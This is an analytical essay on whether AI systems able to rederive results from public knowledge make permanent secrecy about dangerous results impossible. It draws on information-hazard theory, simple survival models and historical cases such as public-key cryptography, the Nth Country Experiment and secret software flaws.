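# Whether AI systems that rederive results from first principles make permanent containment impossible

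## What does it mean to contain a dangerous result?

Containing a dangerous result means keeping people who would do harm with it from learning it or using it. The result may be a scientific finding, a design or a method. Governments contain results when they classify weapons research, and scientists sometimes do so voluntarily. *Removing Knowledge* (Galison, 2004) describes how nuclear scientists chose to stop publishing on fission before the United States entered the Second World War.

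This kind of secrecy works only as long as rediscovery by outsiders is slow, expensive or unlikely. AI systems can now reason at length over large bodies of published science. If they make rediscovery easy, it is doubtful that anyone can contain such a result permanently.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the general term for this danger, "information hazard." *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The restriction to true information matters for containment because, although a false recipe can also hurt people, nobody will independently discover that it is correct.

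Harmful information can be more or less detailed. A blueprint is what Bostrom calls a data hazard, because the danger lies in its specifics. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without specifics, because a well-prepared developer can fill them in. An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially potent item among many that are already public. An adversary has to search through a huge number of possible ways to do harm, so anyone who narrows that search helps them, even by repeating public information.

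The least detailed form is an existence hint, which reveals that a result exists or is possible but not its content. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that something can be done may make others more likely to replicate it. Clumsy secrecy can have the same effect, since an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable.

Existence hints, which reveal that something can be done but not how, seem to be very hard to contain. The Defense Science Board (1970), which advised the US Secretary of Defense, said in a report on secrecy that nobody had ever managed to keep the truly important discoveries secret. Its two examples were that an atomic bomb can be made to work and that hypersonic flight is possible. The claim that nobody had ever succeeded is somewhat suspect, though, because the board could not have cited a successfully hidden discovery as a counterexample.

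### What a secret leaves in place

Only some secrets can be discovered independently. *Subjective and Objective Secrets* (Quist, 1993), part of a long study of US classification, develops a distinction that the physicist L. N. Ridenour drew in 1945. A subjective secret is something people chose, such as the date of a planned invasion. Outsiders cannot work it out, and the planners can change it if it leaks. An objective secret is a fact of nature or a technique that exploits one. Competent people with the right equipment can find it if they ask the right question, and nobody can change it after a leak.

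In 1946, Ridenour explained to a Senate committee the difference between secrets that others can discover for themselves and secrets that they can't. If he thinks of a number and keeps it to himself, his listeners cannot find out what it is. A scientist who withholds a measurable fact is only telling other scientists that "you must find it out for yourself, without my help." Objective secrets, such as that measurable fact, pose a separate containment problem because others can discover them independently.

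Suppose that nobody had ever published a proof that the prime numbers go on forever, and that a mathematician found one and locked it in a safe. Two facts would still stand in the textbooks:

- Every whole number above 1 is divisible by some prime.
- A number that divides two others also divides the difference between them.

Let *N* be the product of the primes in any finite list. Some prime divides *N* + 1. If that prime were on the list, it would also divide *N*, and therefore the difference between the two, which is 1. No prime divides 1, so that prime is missing from the list, and no finite list of primes is complete.

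The safe holds a few lines of writing, but the two facts and the logical relation between them are outside it, so anyone who puts them together has the theorem. *Rederivation* is reaching a withheld result from public information, without access to the secret. The *secrecy gap* is the time between a result's first discovery and its rederivation. If the mathematician found the proof in 1950 and a stranger rederived it in 1990, the gap was forty years. A burglar who opened the safe in 1960 would have ended the secrecy without rederiving anything.

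The difficulty of finding the theorem protected it for those forty years. Somebody had to ask the question, think it worth the time, know both facts and hit on the trick of adding one. An existence hint makes this much easier. For example, a student who hears that a four-line proof exists will stop hunting for the largest prime. The theorem is also a favorable case for the rederiver because it is *derivation-bound*, meaning that public knowledge already fixes the answer and only reasoning is missing. A *data-bound* result needs new observations or experiments.

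Someone rederiving a result need not follow the original route. Quist observes that a fact of nature has one value, but there are usually several technical ways to exploit it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, told Congress in 1945 that his people had found one way of solving their problems and that there were probably others. Hiding a design therefore hides one of an unknown number of solutions. Galison compares censoring individual facts to trying to make a picture unreadable by removing its vital pixels one at a time. Facts are tied to theories and to other facts, so readers can often use what remains in print to narrow down what is missing.

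### Unknown, unused or late

People who want to contain a dangerous result may have different aims. They may want to ensure that nobody who would misuse it ever learns it. They may accept that such people could learn it but want to keep them from acting on it. Or they may only want to delay when it comes out and somebody can use it.

Rederivation defeats the aim of keeping a result unknown, but not necessarily the aim of keeping it unused. Quist distinguishes knowing technical information from being able to apply it, which takes industrial skill, hardware and particular materials. Secrecy can protect the information, but keeping skills and materials from an adversary takes other measures, such as export controls. Some of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A method that needs a factory can therefore stay unused long after it becomes known,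 while a method that runs on an ordinary computer is usable more or less as soon as somebody has it.

In official practice, the main purpose of secrecy is delay. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* (1993) says that classification "buys time." For a weapon system, this time is called lead time. It ends when an adversary discovers the information independently, someone discloses it by accident or on purpose, or the government releases it. If security works as planned, only independent discovery or official release can end it. Lead time that ends in independent discovery is almost the same as the secrecy gap.

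Estimates of how long secrets last have differed. The Defense Science Board guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised against relying on more than one year for anything vital. The five-year figure covers spying and leaks as well as independent discovery, so we can't use it to estimate how long rederivation alone would have taken. By contrast, Quist quotes Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, as saying in 1948 that the view that no secret lasts "flies in the face of the facts." Bush's example was the wartime work on detecting submarines, which only had to stay secret for the length of the war. It is good evidence that delay can be long enough to matter, but no evidence that a secret can last indefinitely.

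A delay may be enough if someone uses it to build a defense. Ridenour went further and argued that a country should not conceal scientific facts at all, but should publish freely and rely on its scientists to stay ahead, a policy he called "security by achievement." That makes sense in a race between states, but it helps much less with a result that one small group could use to do great damage, since the group does not have to be ahead of anybody.

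### Models that reason over the public record

The AI systems in question are mostly built around language models, which are computer programs that take in text and produce text. Developers train a language model instead of writing its rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model processes a vast collection of examples, its *training data*, and how an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside its network when it makes mistakes. Those strengths are numbers called *weights*. After training, the weights largely determine what the model produces in response to a given input.

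A model's weights encode patterns from its training data, so developers can't simply find a document in them and delete it. Developers can remove chosen material before training, which is called data filtering, but this may not remove what the remaining material implies.

Many companies keep their models' weights private and run the models on their own machines, where users can send them requests. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an *open-weight model*. Bengio and colleagues stress that releasing a model this way is irreversible. A hosting site can take the files down, but people who have already copied them can strip out safeguards and use the model where nobody monitors it. If the model can rederive a dangerous result when it is released, its developer cannot later remove that ability from those copies.

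Reasoning systems and AI agents also matter for rederivation. Reasoning systems are models that write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer, and they can work through more steps when given more computing power at the time of use. AI agents pursue a goal over many actions with little human oversight, using tools such as a web browser, a memory or a programming environment.

In the case of the primes, a model whose training data contained the two textbook facts but no proof could try combining them in its intermediate steps. As an agent, it could also run a program on small cases. It would find that 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 is 31, a new prime, and might guess that multiplying the first few primes and adding 1 always gives a prime. Then it would reach 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1, which is 30,031, or 59 × 509. This disproves the guess, but neither factor is among the primes that were multiplied,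 and that observation is most of the proof. If the proof had been in the training data, the model could have produced the same output from recall, so any test of rederivation has to establish what the training data contained.

Here, rederiving a result "from first principles" means starting from the whole public record, including textbooks, papers, datasets, computer code and any existence hints that have got out. The phrase can also suggest starting from bare axioms or the basic laws of physics and building up everything else unaided, but that is far harder, and hardly anyone trying to recover a secret would work that way. For example, the theorem about primes takes four lines to prove from the two textbook facts, but someone starting from the axioms of arithmetic would have to prove those facts first.

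The public record also grows. Quist remarks that the steady worldwide advance of science may lead others to information a government has classified. Each new paper can make a withheld result slightly easier to find, even if its authors don't know that anything has been withheld.

### How long is permanent?

Permanent containment is containment with no planned end. US nuclear secrecy provides a policy precedent. The Atomic Energy Commission held that it could set no practical time limit on the life of classified information, and Quist notes that documents containing nuclear secrets carry no advance date for declassification. Containment with no planned end may not last forever, because somebody may invent a defense that makes the result harmless, and the secrecy can then end. But the people guarding the result cannot predict when that will happen, so they need protection that does not weaken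 in the meantime.

Permanent containment is a demanding standard. Let *p* be the chance that containment fails in any given year, and suppose that the years are independent. The chance that containment survives *n* years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A protection that fails about once a century has *p* = 0.01, so it has about a 37 percent chance of surviving one century and a 5 percent chance of surviving three. That would be excellent security for an invasion date, which has to stay secret only until the invasion, but for a result that stays dangerous indefinitely it is only a long delay. If *p* is ten times smaller, the same decline takes about ten times as long, but the chance of survival still falls toward zero for any fixed *p* above zero. To keep that chance above some positive level forever, the yearly risk has to shrink fast enough that the risks of all future years add up to a finite sum.

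Guardians can somewhat reduce the risk of leaks by limiting how many people know a secret. Quist's *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure* treats the chance of deliberate betrayal as proportional to that number, at roughly one in 100,000 per person. At that rate, a secret shared by a thousand people has about a 1 percent chance of being betrayed, and one shared by ten people has about a 0.01 percent chance. Quist warns that the per-person figure could be off by a factor of ten.

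Telling fewer people about a result doesn't stop rederivation, because a rederiver is by definition someone who wasn't told. The yearly risk of rederivation depends on how many outsiders are looking, how good their tools are and how much of the surrounding science is published. Unless outsiders lose interest, better tools and more published science raise this risk over time, but containment can be permanent only if the risk falls.

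## How does the argument from rederivation run?

The case that AI makes lasting secrecy impossible has five premises:

1. The result follows from public knowledge.
2. AI systems can make the derivation.
3. Making it becomes cheap.
4. Many parties have AI systems that can make it.
5. At least one of those parties looks for the result, finds it and does not keep it secret.

If all five hold, secrecy about the result cannot last.

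Whether a result follows from public knowledge depends on the world, and in particular on what scientists have already published. Derivation-bound results follow from public knowledge and data-bound ones don't, and better reasoning can't turn one kind into the other. What AI systems can derive, and how much computation they need to do it, depend mostly on the AI, although some derivations might need a great deal of computation whatever the system's design. How many parties have capable systems depends on whether developers release open-weight models, whom they allow to use their other models, and what governments forbid.

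The premise that somebody will look for a result and then disclose it is also political, because it depends on what people want and who can stop them. It makes secrecy a *weakest-link* problem, in which protection is only as good as the least careful participant. If a thousand groups can find a result, it becomes public as soon as one of them publishes it.

Someone who is 90 percent sure of each of the argument's five premises, given the ones before it, should be only 59 percent sure that all of them hold. But permanent containment has to last through every future year, so a skeptic of the argument has to find a premise that stays false. A premise that is false today and becomes true in 2040 only postpones the conclusion.

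### Where the argument comes from

The general idea is older than language models. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectured that if scientific and technological development never effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He called this the technological completion conjecture. He thinks researchers' short-term choices affect when a capability arrives, but not whether it does. Even if everybody neglects the direct route to it, better instruments and better general understanding may one day make that route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

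Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology could be physically possible but too hard to develop with any amount of effort. Or people could be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continues.

The conjecture does not by itself imply that secrets come out. It holds if anyone obtains the capability, and the people guarding a dangerous result may already have it. It also has no deadline, so it would hold even if the capability took ten thousand years to arrive. Bostrom's argument for the conjecture is more useful here than the conjecture itself, because general progress that makes a neglected route easy makes it easy for outsiders too.

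In a 2026 online debate about data filtering, one commenter applied similar reasoning to AI. The commenter argued that dangerous technologies that already exist could in principle be derived again, because humans derived them once. A sufficiently intelligent model could therefore work them out even without tools, and protection would depend on the model declining to help.

If humans have already discovered a result, that is good evidence that it can be reached, but much weaker evidence that anyone can reach it by reasoning alone. The original discoverers often relied on experiments, and unless the findings of those experiments are public, rederiving the result requires new data. One success also doesn't mean that the next will take few resources.

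O'Brien (2026), who led an earlier study in which data filtering worked well, now expects that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models improve. This only partly supports the commenter, because O'Brien worries mainly that users can supply the missing material themselves.

### How long would a secret last?

Suppose that *N* groups outside the secret could each find the result, at a rate of *r* per year. In a very short stretch of time d*t*, one group finds it with probability *r* d*t*. If the groups are independent, the chance that none of them finds it in that stretch is about 1 − *Nr* d*t*. Multiplying these chances together over *t* years gives the probability that the result is still secret:

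*S*(*t*) = exp(−*Nrt*)

The average wait until the first discovery is 1/(*Nr*) years.

With 20 groups and a rate of 0.5 percent a year, *Nr* is 0.1, so the average wait is ten years and the secret has a 37 percent chance of lasting that long. If AI allows 2,000 groups to try and raises each group's rate to 5 percent a year, *Nr* becomes 100 and the average wait falls to under four days. Discovery is a thousand times faster because there are a hundred times as many groups, each with ten times the rate. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real secret.

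Some of the groups that found the result would keep it secret. But even if 99 percent of them did, about one of the 2,000 groups would still find and disclose it each year. By the end of the first year, nearly a hundred other groups would also know the result and be keeping it secret, and any of them could leak it.

David Robert Grimes used similar mathematics in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) to model leaks by people inside a secret, leaving out exposure by outsiders. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), he worked through an imaginary hoax involving 52,765 employees of public health bodies. Each had only about a one in 13 million chance of exposing it in a given week, but the overall chance of exposure reached 50 percent after 171 weeks. A secret can therefore end within a few years, even if each person is very unlikely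 to expose it, when enough people are able to.

Grimes had at first multiplied the rate by the elapsed time, which is right only if the rate stays constant. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced that product with an integral, which adds up a changing rate over time. Rederivation needs the same treatment, because both the number of capable groups and the quality of their tools change:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ *N*(*s*)*r*(*s*) d*s*)

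The secret has a chance of lasting forever only if this integral stays finite over all future time, just as the yearly risks had to add up to a finite sum. In each row of the table below, the total rate *Nr* starts at 0.1 per year.

| How the total rate changes | Still secret after 10 years | After 100 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every five years | 11% | practically 0 | 0 |
| Stays constant | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
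| Falls slowly, as 1/(10 + *t*) | 50% | 9% | 0 |
| Halves every five years | 58% | 49% | 49% |

If the rate falls as 1/(10 + *t*), it approaches zero, but the secret is still certain to come out eventually because the rate's integral grows without limit. For permanent containment to be possible, the rate must keep falling, and fast enough that the integral stays finite. That might happen if outsiders lost interest, research effectively stopped, or governments restricted capable AI more and more tightly.

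Secrecy may only have to last until somebody finds a defense. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make the related point that when a risky technology already exists, further development can lower the cumulative risk of catastrophe by bringing solutions sooner. Suppose a defense arrives at a constant rate *d*, independently of any rediscovery. The chance that it comes before the first rediscovery is *d*/(*d* + *Nr*). If the defense takes ten years on average, the chance is 50 percent against the 20 groups and about one in a thousand against the 2,000. If AI also made the search for a defense a thousand times faster, the chance would return to 50 percent. So the outcome depends on whether AI speeds up rederivation more than it speeds up the search for a defense.

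### What if everyone has the same blind spots?

The survival formula assumes that the groups succeed or fail independently. If all 2,000 groups instead use copies of one AI model and ask it the same question in the same way, they will tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case they amount to a single group, which at 5 percent a year takes 20 years on average. The expected wait for the same *N* and *r* can therefore range from four days to 20 years, depending on how alike the attempts are.

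Different models make some of the same mistakes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true. They measured how closely pairs of models matched in the false claims they accepted, from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (a perfect match). With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Another method gave 0.42 and 0.35. Using models from several developers therefore adds some variety, but less than one might hope.

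*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a much higher figure for forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of three older models (GPT-4o, a Claude and a Gemini) had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If this also holds for research, replacing human searchers with AI systems would increase the number of attempts but make them less varied. But neither forecasting nor judging claims is much like deriving a new result, so these numbers can't be used directly in the survival formula.

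Correlations between pairs of models also leave out the chance that every model fails, which matters most to a guardian. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that, for three or more models, pairwise figures cannot determine this chance even in principle. All the models failed on the same 5.2 percent of a set of open-ended mathematics problems, about 2.5 times the share predicted from pairwise correlations. But for each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of the 52 models answered correctly.

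The 5.2 percent may be too high, because a problem with a wrong answer key would look like a shared blind spot. The science questions were multiple choice, so a few lucky guesses among the 52 models could hide a blind spot that all of them shared.

To add a shared blind spot to the formula, let *b* be the chance that no group's AI can find the result at all. The chance that the secret survives is then *b* + (1 − *b*)exp(−*Nrt*). If *b* is 5 percent, the 2,000 groups will find nearly everything they can within a month, and the remaining 5 percent of secrets will survive only as long as the blind spot does. Developers keep training new models, and guardians would have to test each one to learn whether their secret was still safe.

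### Someone has to ask the question

A group can't find an answer until it takes up the question, so *r* = *aq*, where *a* is the rate at which a group takes up the question and *q* is the chance that it succeeds when it does. A rate of 0.5 percent a year could mean that each group tries about once a century and succeeds half the time.

Better reasoning raises *q*, but *q* can't exceed 1, so even a perfect reasoner would only double *r* in this example. To reach 5 percent a year, the groups would also have to ask the question at least five times as often. Low costs make this easier, because a group can then work through a long list of questions, including ones it has no special reason to ask. Still, a result that answers a question nobody has thought of may stay secret long after AI becomes able to derive it.

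An existence hint can remove much of this protection, and a recent case in cryptography involved an unusually pure one. Around mid-2025, the quantum computing researcher Craig Gidney found a way to make a future quantum attack on widely used cryptography need far fewer computing resources. In March 2026, Gidney and colleagues at Google announced the result but withheld the method. They published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that a claim is true without learning the information behind it. Google's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* says the aim was to let people verify the threat without showing bad actors how to carry out the attack.

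The method stayed secret for about two months after the announcement. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, then published a design that needs similar resources to Google's, slightly more on one measure and slightly less on another. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, wrote that the key ideas were the same and that Schrottenloher had worked them out from the Google team's earlier papers. The method was therefore secret for about a year in total, and outsiders had the announcement as a hint for the last two months.

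Gidney gives several reasons why announcing a hidden solution speeds up the search for it:

- **Attention.** Quantum computing is a tiny field, and Gidney thinks that wide publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. In the survival formula, that change alone would cut an average wait of ten years to about five weeks.
- **Confidence.** People who know that a solution exists don't have to consider the possibility that there is none. Gidney's example is George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.
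- **Direction.** Often the hard part is knowing that a problem is worth working on at all.

Attention and direction mostly raise *N* and *a*. Confidence raises *q* because searchers who expect to succeed are less likely to give up early. Google's announcement also included the resources its method required, so outsiders knew how good a solution to aim for.

The timing does not prove that the hint led to the rederivation. Gidney's team had published the paper containing the main clue about four months before the announcement. If outsiders were already likely to find the method about once every two months on average, the chance that nobody found it in those four months would still have been 14 percent. Somebody could also have found it and said nothing. By Gidney's account, a person rederived the method by reading papers, so the case is better evidence about hints than about AI.

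AI had a larger part in what followed. Gidney reported that other people were setting up a public challenge as a direct result of the announcement. In *ECDSA.Fail*, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) describe how more than a hundred participants and their AI agents posted improvements to a shared leaderboard. By July 26, less than two months after Schrottenloher's paper, their best score was more than 50 percent better than the score implied by Google's figures. Long and colleagues caution that the two scores were calculated under different accounting conventions and for somewhat different tasks. The participants could also build on published designs, so the contest is a poor test of rederivation from scratch. It does support Gidney's point about attention, since the announcement of one withheld result drew more than a hundred entrants to the problem.

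Guardians can avoid giving a hint by saying nothing, but then they can't warn the people who need to prepare a defense. Google wanted to give that warning, and Gidney did not expect the secret to last the year.

### Impossible, or just not enough?

If the five premises are true, secrecy alone is not enough for permanent containment. The claim that containment is impossible is much stronger and needs a further premise, that once people know the result, nothing else, such as export controls or a defense, will stop those who would do harm from using it. Bostrom makes a similar distinction about the completion conjecture, noting that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all.

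The quantum case fits the weaker conclusion. Secrecy failed within months, but the attack requires a far more capable quantum computer than any that exists. Gidney puts the chance of such a machine within years at between 10 and 50 percent. Google recommends that cryptocurrency networks move to quantum-resistant cryptography before one is built. If they do so in time, the method will be of little use against them even though it is public.

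Gidney now thinks that the team should publish openly, since withholding the method brought negligible benefits and many drawbacks. That advice is reasonable when a defense already exists and the machine an attacker would need does not, but it is much less reasonable for a dangerous method that runs on an ordinary computer and has no known defense.

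## How often were secret results found again before AI?

How long a secret lasts depends on how often outsiders find it. The oldest evidence on how often people repeat each other's discoveries comes from open science. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. According to *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010), the two sociologists searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. For example, at least six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railroad. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor.

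The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases "multiples." He examined 264 of them in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961) and wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that the history of science contains thousands. He thought multiples become likely once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. He believed this applied even to the discoveries of geniuses, which other people would eventually have made, though it would have taken a considerable number of less talented scientists. If so, a discoverer's brilliance can delay the rediscovery of a secret but not prevent it.

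*Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports critics' objection that some cases fit the label much better than others. Ogburn and Thomas noted that five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, but James Rumsey's boat pumped out a jet of water and Robert Fulton's used paddle wheels. This is a multiple if any "boat driven by steam" counts as the same invention, but several inventions with one inventor each if the mechanism matters. For containment, the looser count is often more useful, because an outsider who wants to do harm only needs a version that works. It can also mislead, since two results may share a name when only one is dangerous.

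A list of multiples also leaves out failed attempts. Merton warned that we usually don't know how many other people worked on a problem without solving it, so we can't say how many scientists it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. The 148 cases show that independent discovery happens, but they don't give a rate, and in most of them nobody was trying to hide the result.

### Public-key cryptography

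Public-key cryptography is a closer parallel, because one group hid it and another group later published it. It lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Each person publishes one key, which anybody can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key that unlocks it. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out in 1970 that this was possible. Two of his colleagues then found practical methods, Clifford Cocks in 1973 and Malcolm Williamson in 1974, and GCHQ kept all of this work secret.

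In 1976, the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea, along with a method that was essentially Williamson's. In 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a method that was essentially Cocks's. The idea therefore stayed secret for about six years, Cocks's method for about four and Williamson's for about two. GCHQ didn't acknowledge its work until 1997, so for about twenty years the public had the result without knowing that anyone had hidden it.

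This was a derivation-bound result, because finding it required mathematics but no new data. Publishing the idea also seems to have sped up the search for methods. GCHQ took three years to get from Ellis's idea to Cocks's method, while outsiders found a method about a year after Diffie and Hellman publicly described what to look for.

Official pressure did little to hold back outside researchers. In *Lessons from Suppressing Research*, the computer scientist Bellovin (2011) recalls that the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to suppress academic work on cryptography in the 1960s and 1970s. A study group then recommended a voluntary system in which the NSA could ask researchers to withhold papers. Bellovin judges that this failed even to slow research.

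Suppressing research can also alert outsiders to it. After American physicists stopped publishing on fission in 1940, the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov noticed the absence of papers and concluded that the Americans and British were working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin about it, and Bellovin thinks this may have been the crucial factor in the Soviet decision to go ahead.

### The Nth Country Experiment

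In 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began an experiment to see whether people without access to secrets could design a nuclear weapon. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records, has collected the surviving documents. Livermore chose two physicists with recent PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

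The physicists could use only unclassified literature, though the laboratory gave them computing and other unclassified technical support. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no one's expression could give away an answer. Livermore expected the project to last a year, but it took about three and ended in 1967 with a "hypothetical test" of the final design. According to Dobson, James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at the laboratory, told the physicists that the device would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima's.

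Nobody built the device, so the experiment did not test whether a small country could have produced the nuclear material, made the parts and got them to work together. On tacit knowledge, Frank argued that understanding is much harder to transfer than blueprints.

The participants also weren't typical outsiders. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded, and said that these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. Unlike the wartime scientists, they knew from the start that a bomb could be built, and they had two more decades of literature. They also reported possible security leaks, both at the laboratory and in the open literature, so their sources may have contained some secrets.

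Most importantly, Livermore gave them the problem, so in the formula *r* = *aq*, their success is evidence about *q*, the chance that a capable group succeeds once it takes up a problem, but not about *a*, how often groups take it up. The experiment also doesn't measure a secrecy gap, because the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested their own bombs in the 22 years between the first bomb and the Livermore design.

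### Secrets that leave no record

We know about the cryptography case because the secrecy ended. If no outsider had ever found the method, GCHQ might still be keeping it secret, and the case would not appear in any history of rediscovery. Collections of famous cases therefore overstate how often secret results are found again.

Other gaps in the record make secrets look safer than they are. An outsider who finds a secret and says nothing leaves no record, so several groups may know a result that its keepers think only they have. Even when a secret is known to have got out, the cause may be unclear. Around 1990, Bellovin invented an attack on the internet's naming system, decided not to publish it and shared the paper with trusted colleagues. Attackers eventually used the method, but Bellovin doesn't know whether somebody leaked it, stole it or found it independently.

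To avoid these problems, a researcher would have to start with a set of secrets and follow all of them, including those nobody finds again. Software flaws come closest to making this possible. A flaw that lets an intruder into a program is present in every copy of that version, so anyone who studies the program might find it. Some finders report flaws to the developers, who write a fix. Others, including governments, keep them secret so they can use them.

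### How long do secret software flaws last?

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), draws on records of 207 zero-day software flaws and the tools that exploited them. The records span 14 years and came from a private group that had kept most of the flaws secret for its own use. By the end of that period, outsiders had found and disclosed about 40 percent of the flaws.

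For 127 flaws with suitable records, Ablon and Bogart estimated how long secrecy lasted. They didn't leave out flaws that were still secret, but counted each one for as long as they had been able to observe it. This largely avoids the bias in lists of famous rediscoveries. They found that:

- a quarter of the flaws became public within about 1.5 years;
- half became public within about 5 years;
- a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5 years.

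The secrets lasted 6.9 years on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8. Ablon and Bogart calculated this average by assuming a constant rate of discovery, as in the simplest version of the survival formula. At that rate, about 1 percent of secrets would last 30 years, but the data cover only 14 years, so we can't tell whether the rate stays constant for 30.

A typical flaw therefore stayed secret for about as long as the idea of public-key cryptography did. Flaws that stayed secret for a decade or more had the longest gaps in this evidence, and some of those gaps had no known end. About 79 of the 207 flaws were still secret, as far as anyone knew, when data collection stopped in 2016.

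Ablon and Bogart compared how long software flaws stayed secret by type of flaw, system affected and kind of attack, and found no statistically significant differences. Even flaws in programs whose source code anyone could read had an average life of 6.5 years, compared with 6.9 for programs with private code. The sample was small, so real differences may exist, but the people keeping these flaws secret could not have used it to predict which ones would last.

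Software flaws are an imperfect stand-in for scientific results because developers keep rewriting code. These rewrites removed about a tenth of the flaws without anyone reporting them as security problems. Facts of nature don't change, so outsiders have unlimited time to find them.

### Why two studies found different rates

Ablon and Bogart also calculated that outsiders would find and disclose a median of 5.8 percent of a stock of secret flaws in a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) reported a higher rate in *Taking Stock*. They examined 2,679 reported flaws, nearly all serious, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. A second, independent finder had also reported 12.7 percent of these flaws. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome and 21.9 percent for Android.

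Their first published estimate had been 15 to 20 percent. Herr and Schneier (2017) explained in *What You See Is What You Get* that many of the apparent duplicates for Chrome came from Google's own automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw more than once.

The two studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart tracked flaws that skilled specialists had chosen to keep secret and checked whether anyone else made them public. Herr and colleagues started with flaws that someone had already reported, often through programs in which companies pay for reports and many people are looking. Those flaws may be easier to find. More than 60 percent of the second reports for Chrome and Android came within a month of the first, which suggests that people were often searching the same places at the same time.

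Herr and colleagues could also observe rediscovery only until the developer released a fix, because there is little reason to report a flaw after that. Some duplicates never entered the records. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, had been in the code for years when two groups found it within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. The true rate is therefore probably higher than 12.7 percent.

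The 5.8 percent figure may also be too low. An average life of 6.9 years implies that outsiders find 13 to 14 percent of the remaining secrets each year, more than twice the rate that Ablon and Bogart give for a stock of flaws. Much of the difference seems to come from how the flaws were counted. The 5.8 percent is a median across years that varied widely, and its base includes flaws of unknown status and flaws that code rewrites had removed. The estimate of average life excludes both groups. The higher figure is more relevant to how long a secret will last while it can still be found.

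Actual government secrets are much harder to study, but a leak of NSA hacking tools provided some evidence. Herr and colleagues note that outsiders had already found one of the five serious flaws in the leak. That 20 percent rate is based on only five flaws, and nobody outside the agency knows how typical they were.

### Has AI made rediscovery more common?

People are now finding software flaws much faster. *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (The Star, 2026) reports that Microsoft disclosed 642 flaws in July 2026, nearly five times as many as in July 2025. Google fixed 433 in one Chrome update, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier, and attributes the increase to better AI models and more investment. These figures count all discoveries, so they don't show how often someone found a flaw that somebody else was already keeping secret.

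Finding five times as many flaws would cut the average life of a secret flaw from 6.9 years to about 1.4, if the extra discoveries came evenly from the same pool as the secret flaws. Secret flaws would last longer than that if AI systems mostly found the easy flaws, which specialists are less likely to rely on.

The direct evidence on rediscovery is still anecdotal. In April 2026, an engineer at the software company Red Hat wrote on a public security mailing list that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws during the embargo, when those involved keep a flaw quiet until a fix is ready (Lang, 2026). Another participant, Jacob Bachmeyer, had argued that developers should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public, because the model will give a similar answer to anyone who asks a similar question.

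One contributor to the same discussion, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), disagreed. They had seen little evidence of duplicates, having reported about a dozen flaws to a major project without anyone calling one a duplicate. If the duplicate rate were still 12.7 percent, twelve reports would include no duplicates about 20 percent of the time. At a rate of 25 percent, that would happen only about 3 percent of the time. This is some evidence against a large increase in that one project, but it can't rule out the increase that Lang describes elsewhere.

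## Which results can be reached by reasoning, and which need new data?

The argument from rederivation applies only to results that follow from public knowledge, so we need a way to tell which results do. Outsiders could discover public-key cryptography independently because the mathematics behind it was already public. But much of science requires new data. For example, nobody can work out by reasoning alone how many trout live in a particular lake.

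A result can be classified by listing every candidate answer to the question it addresses and crossing out those that contradict the public record or anything that follows from it. The result is derivation-bound if one candidate remains and data-bound if several do, in which case only a new observation can rule out more.

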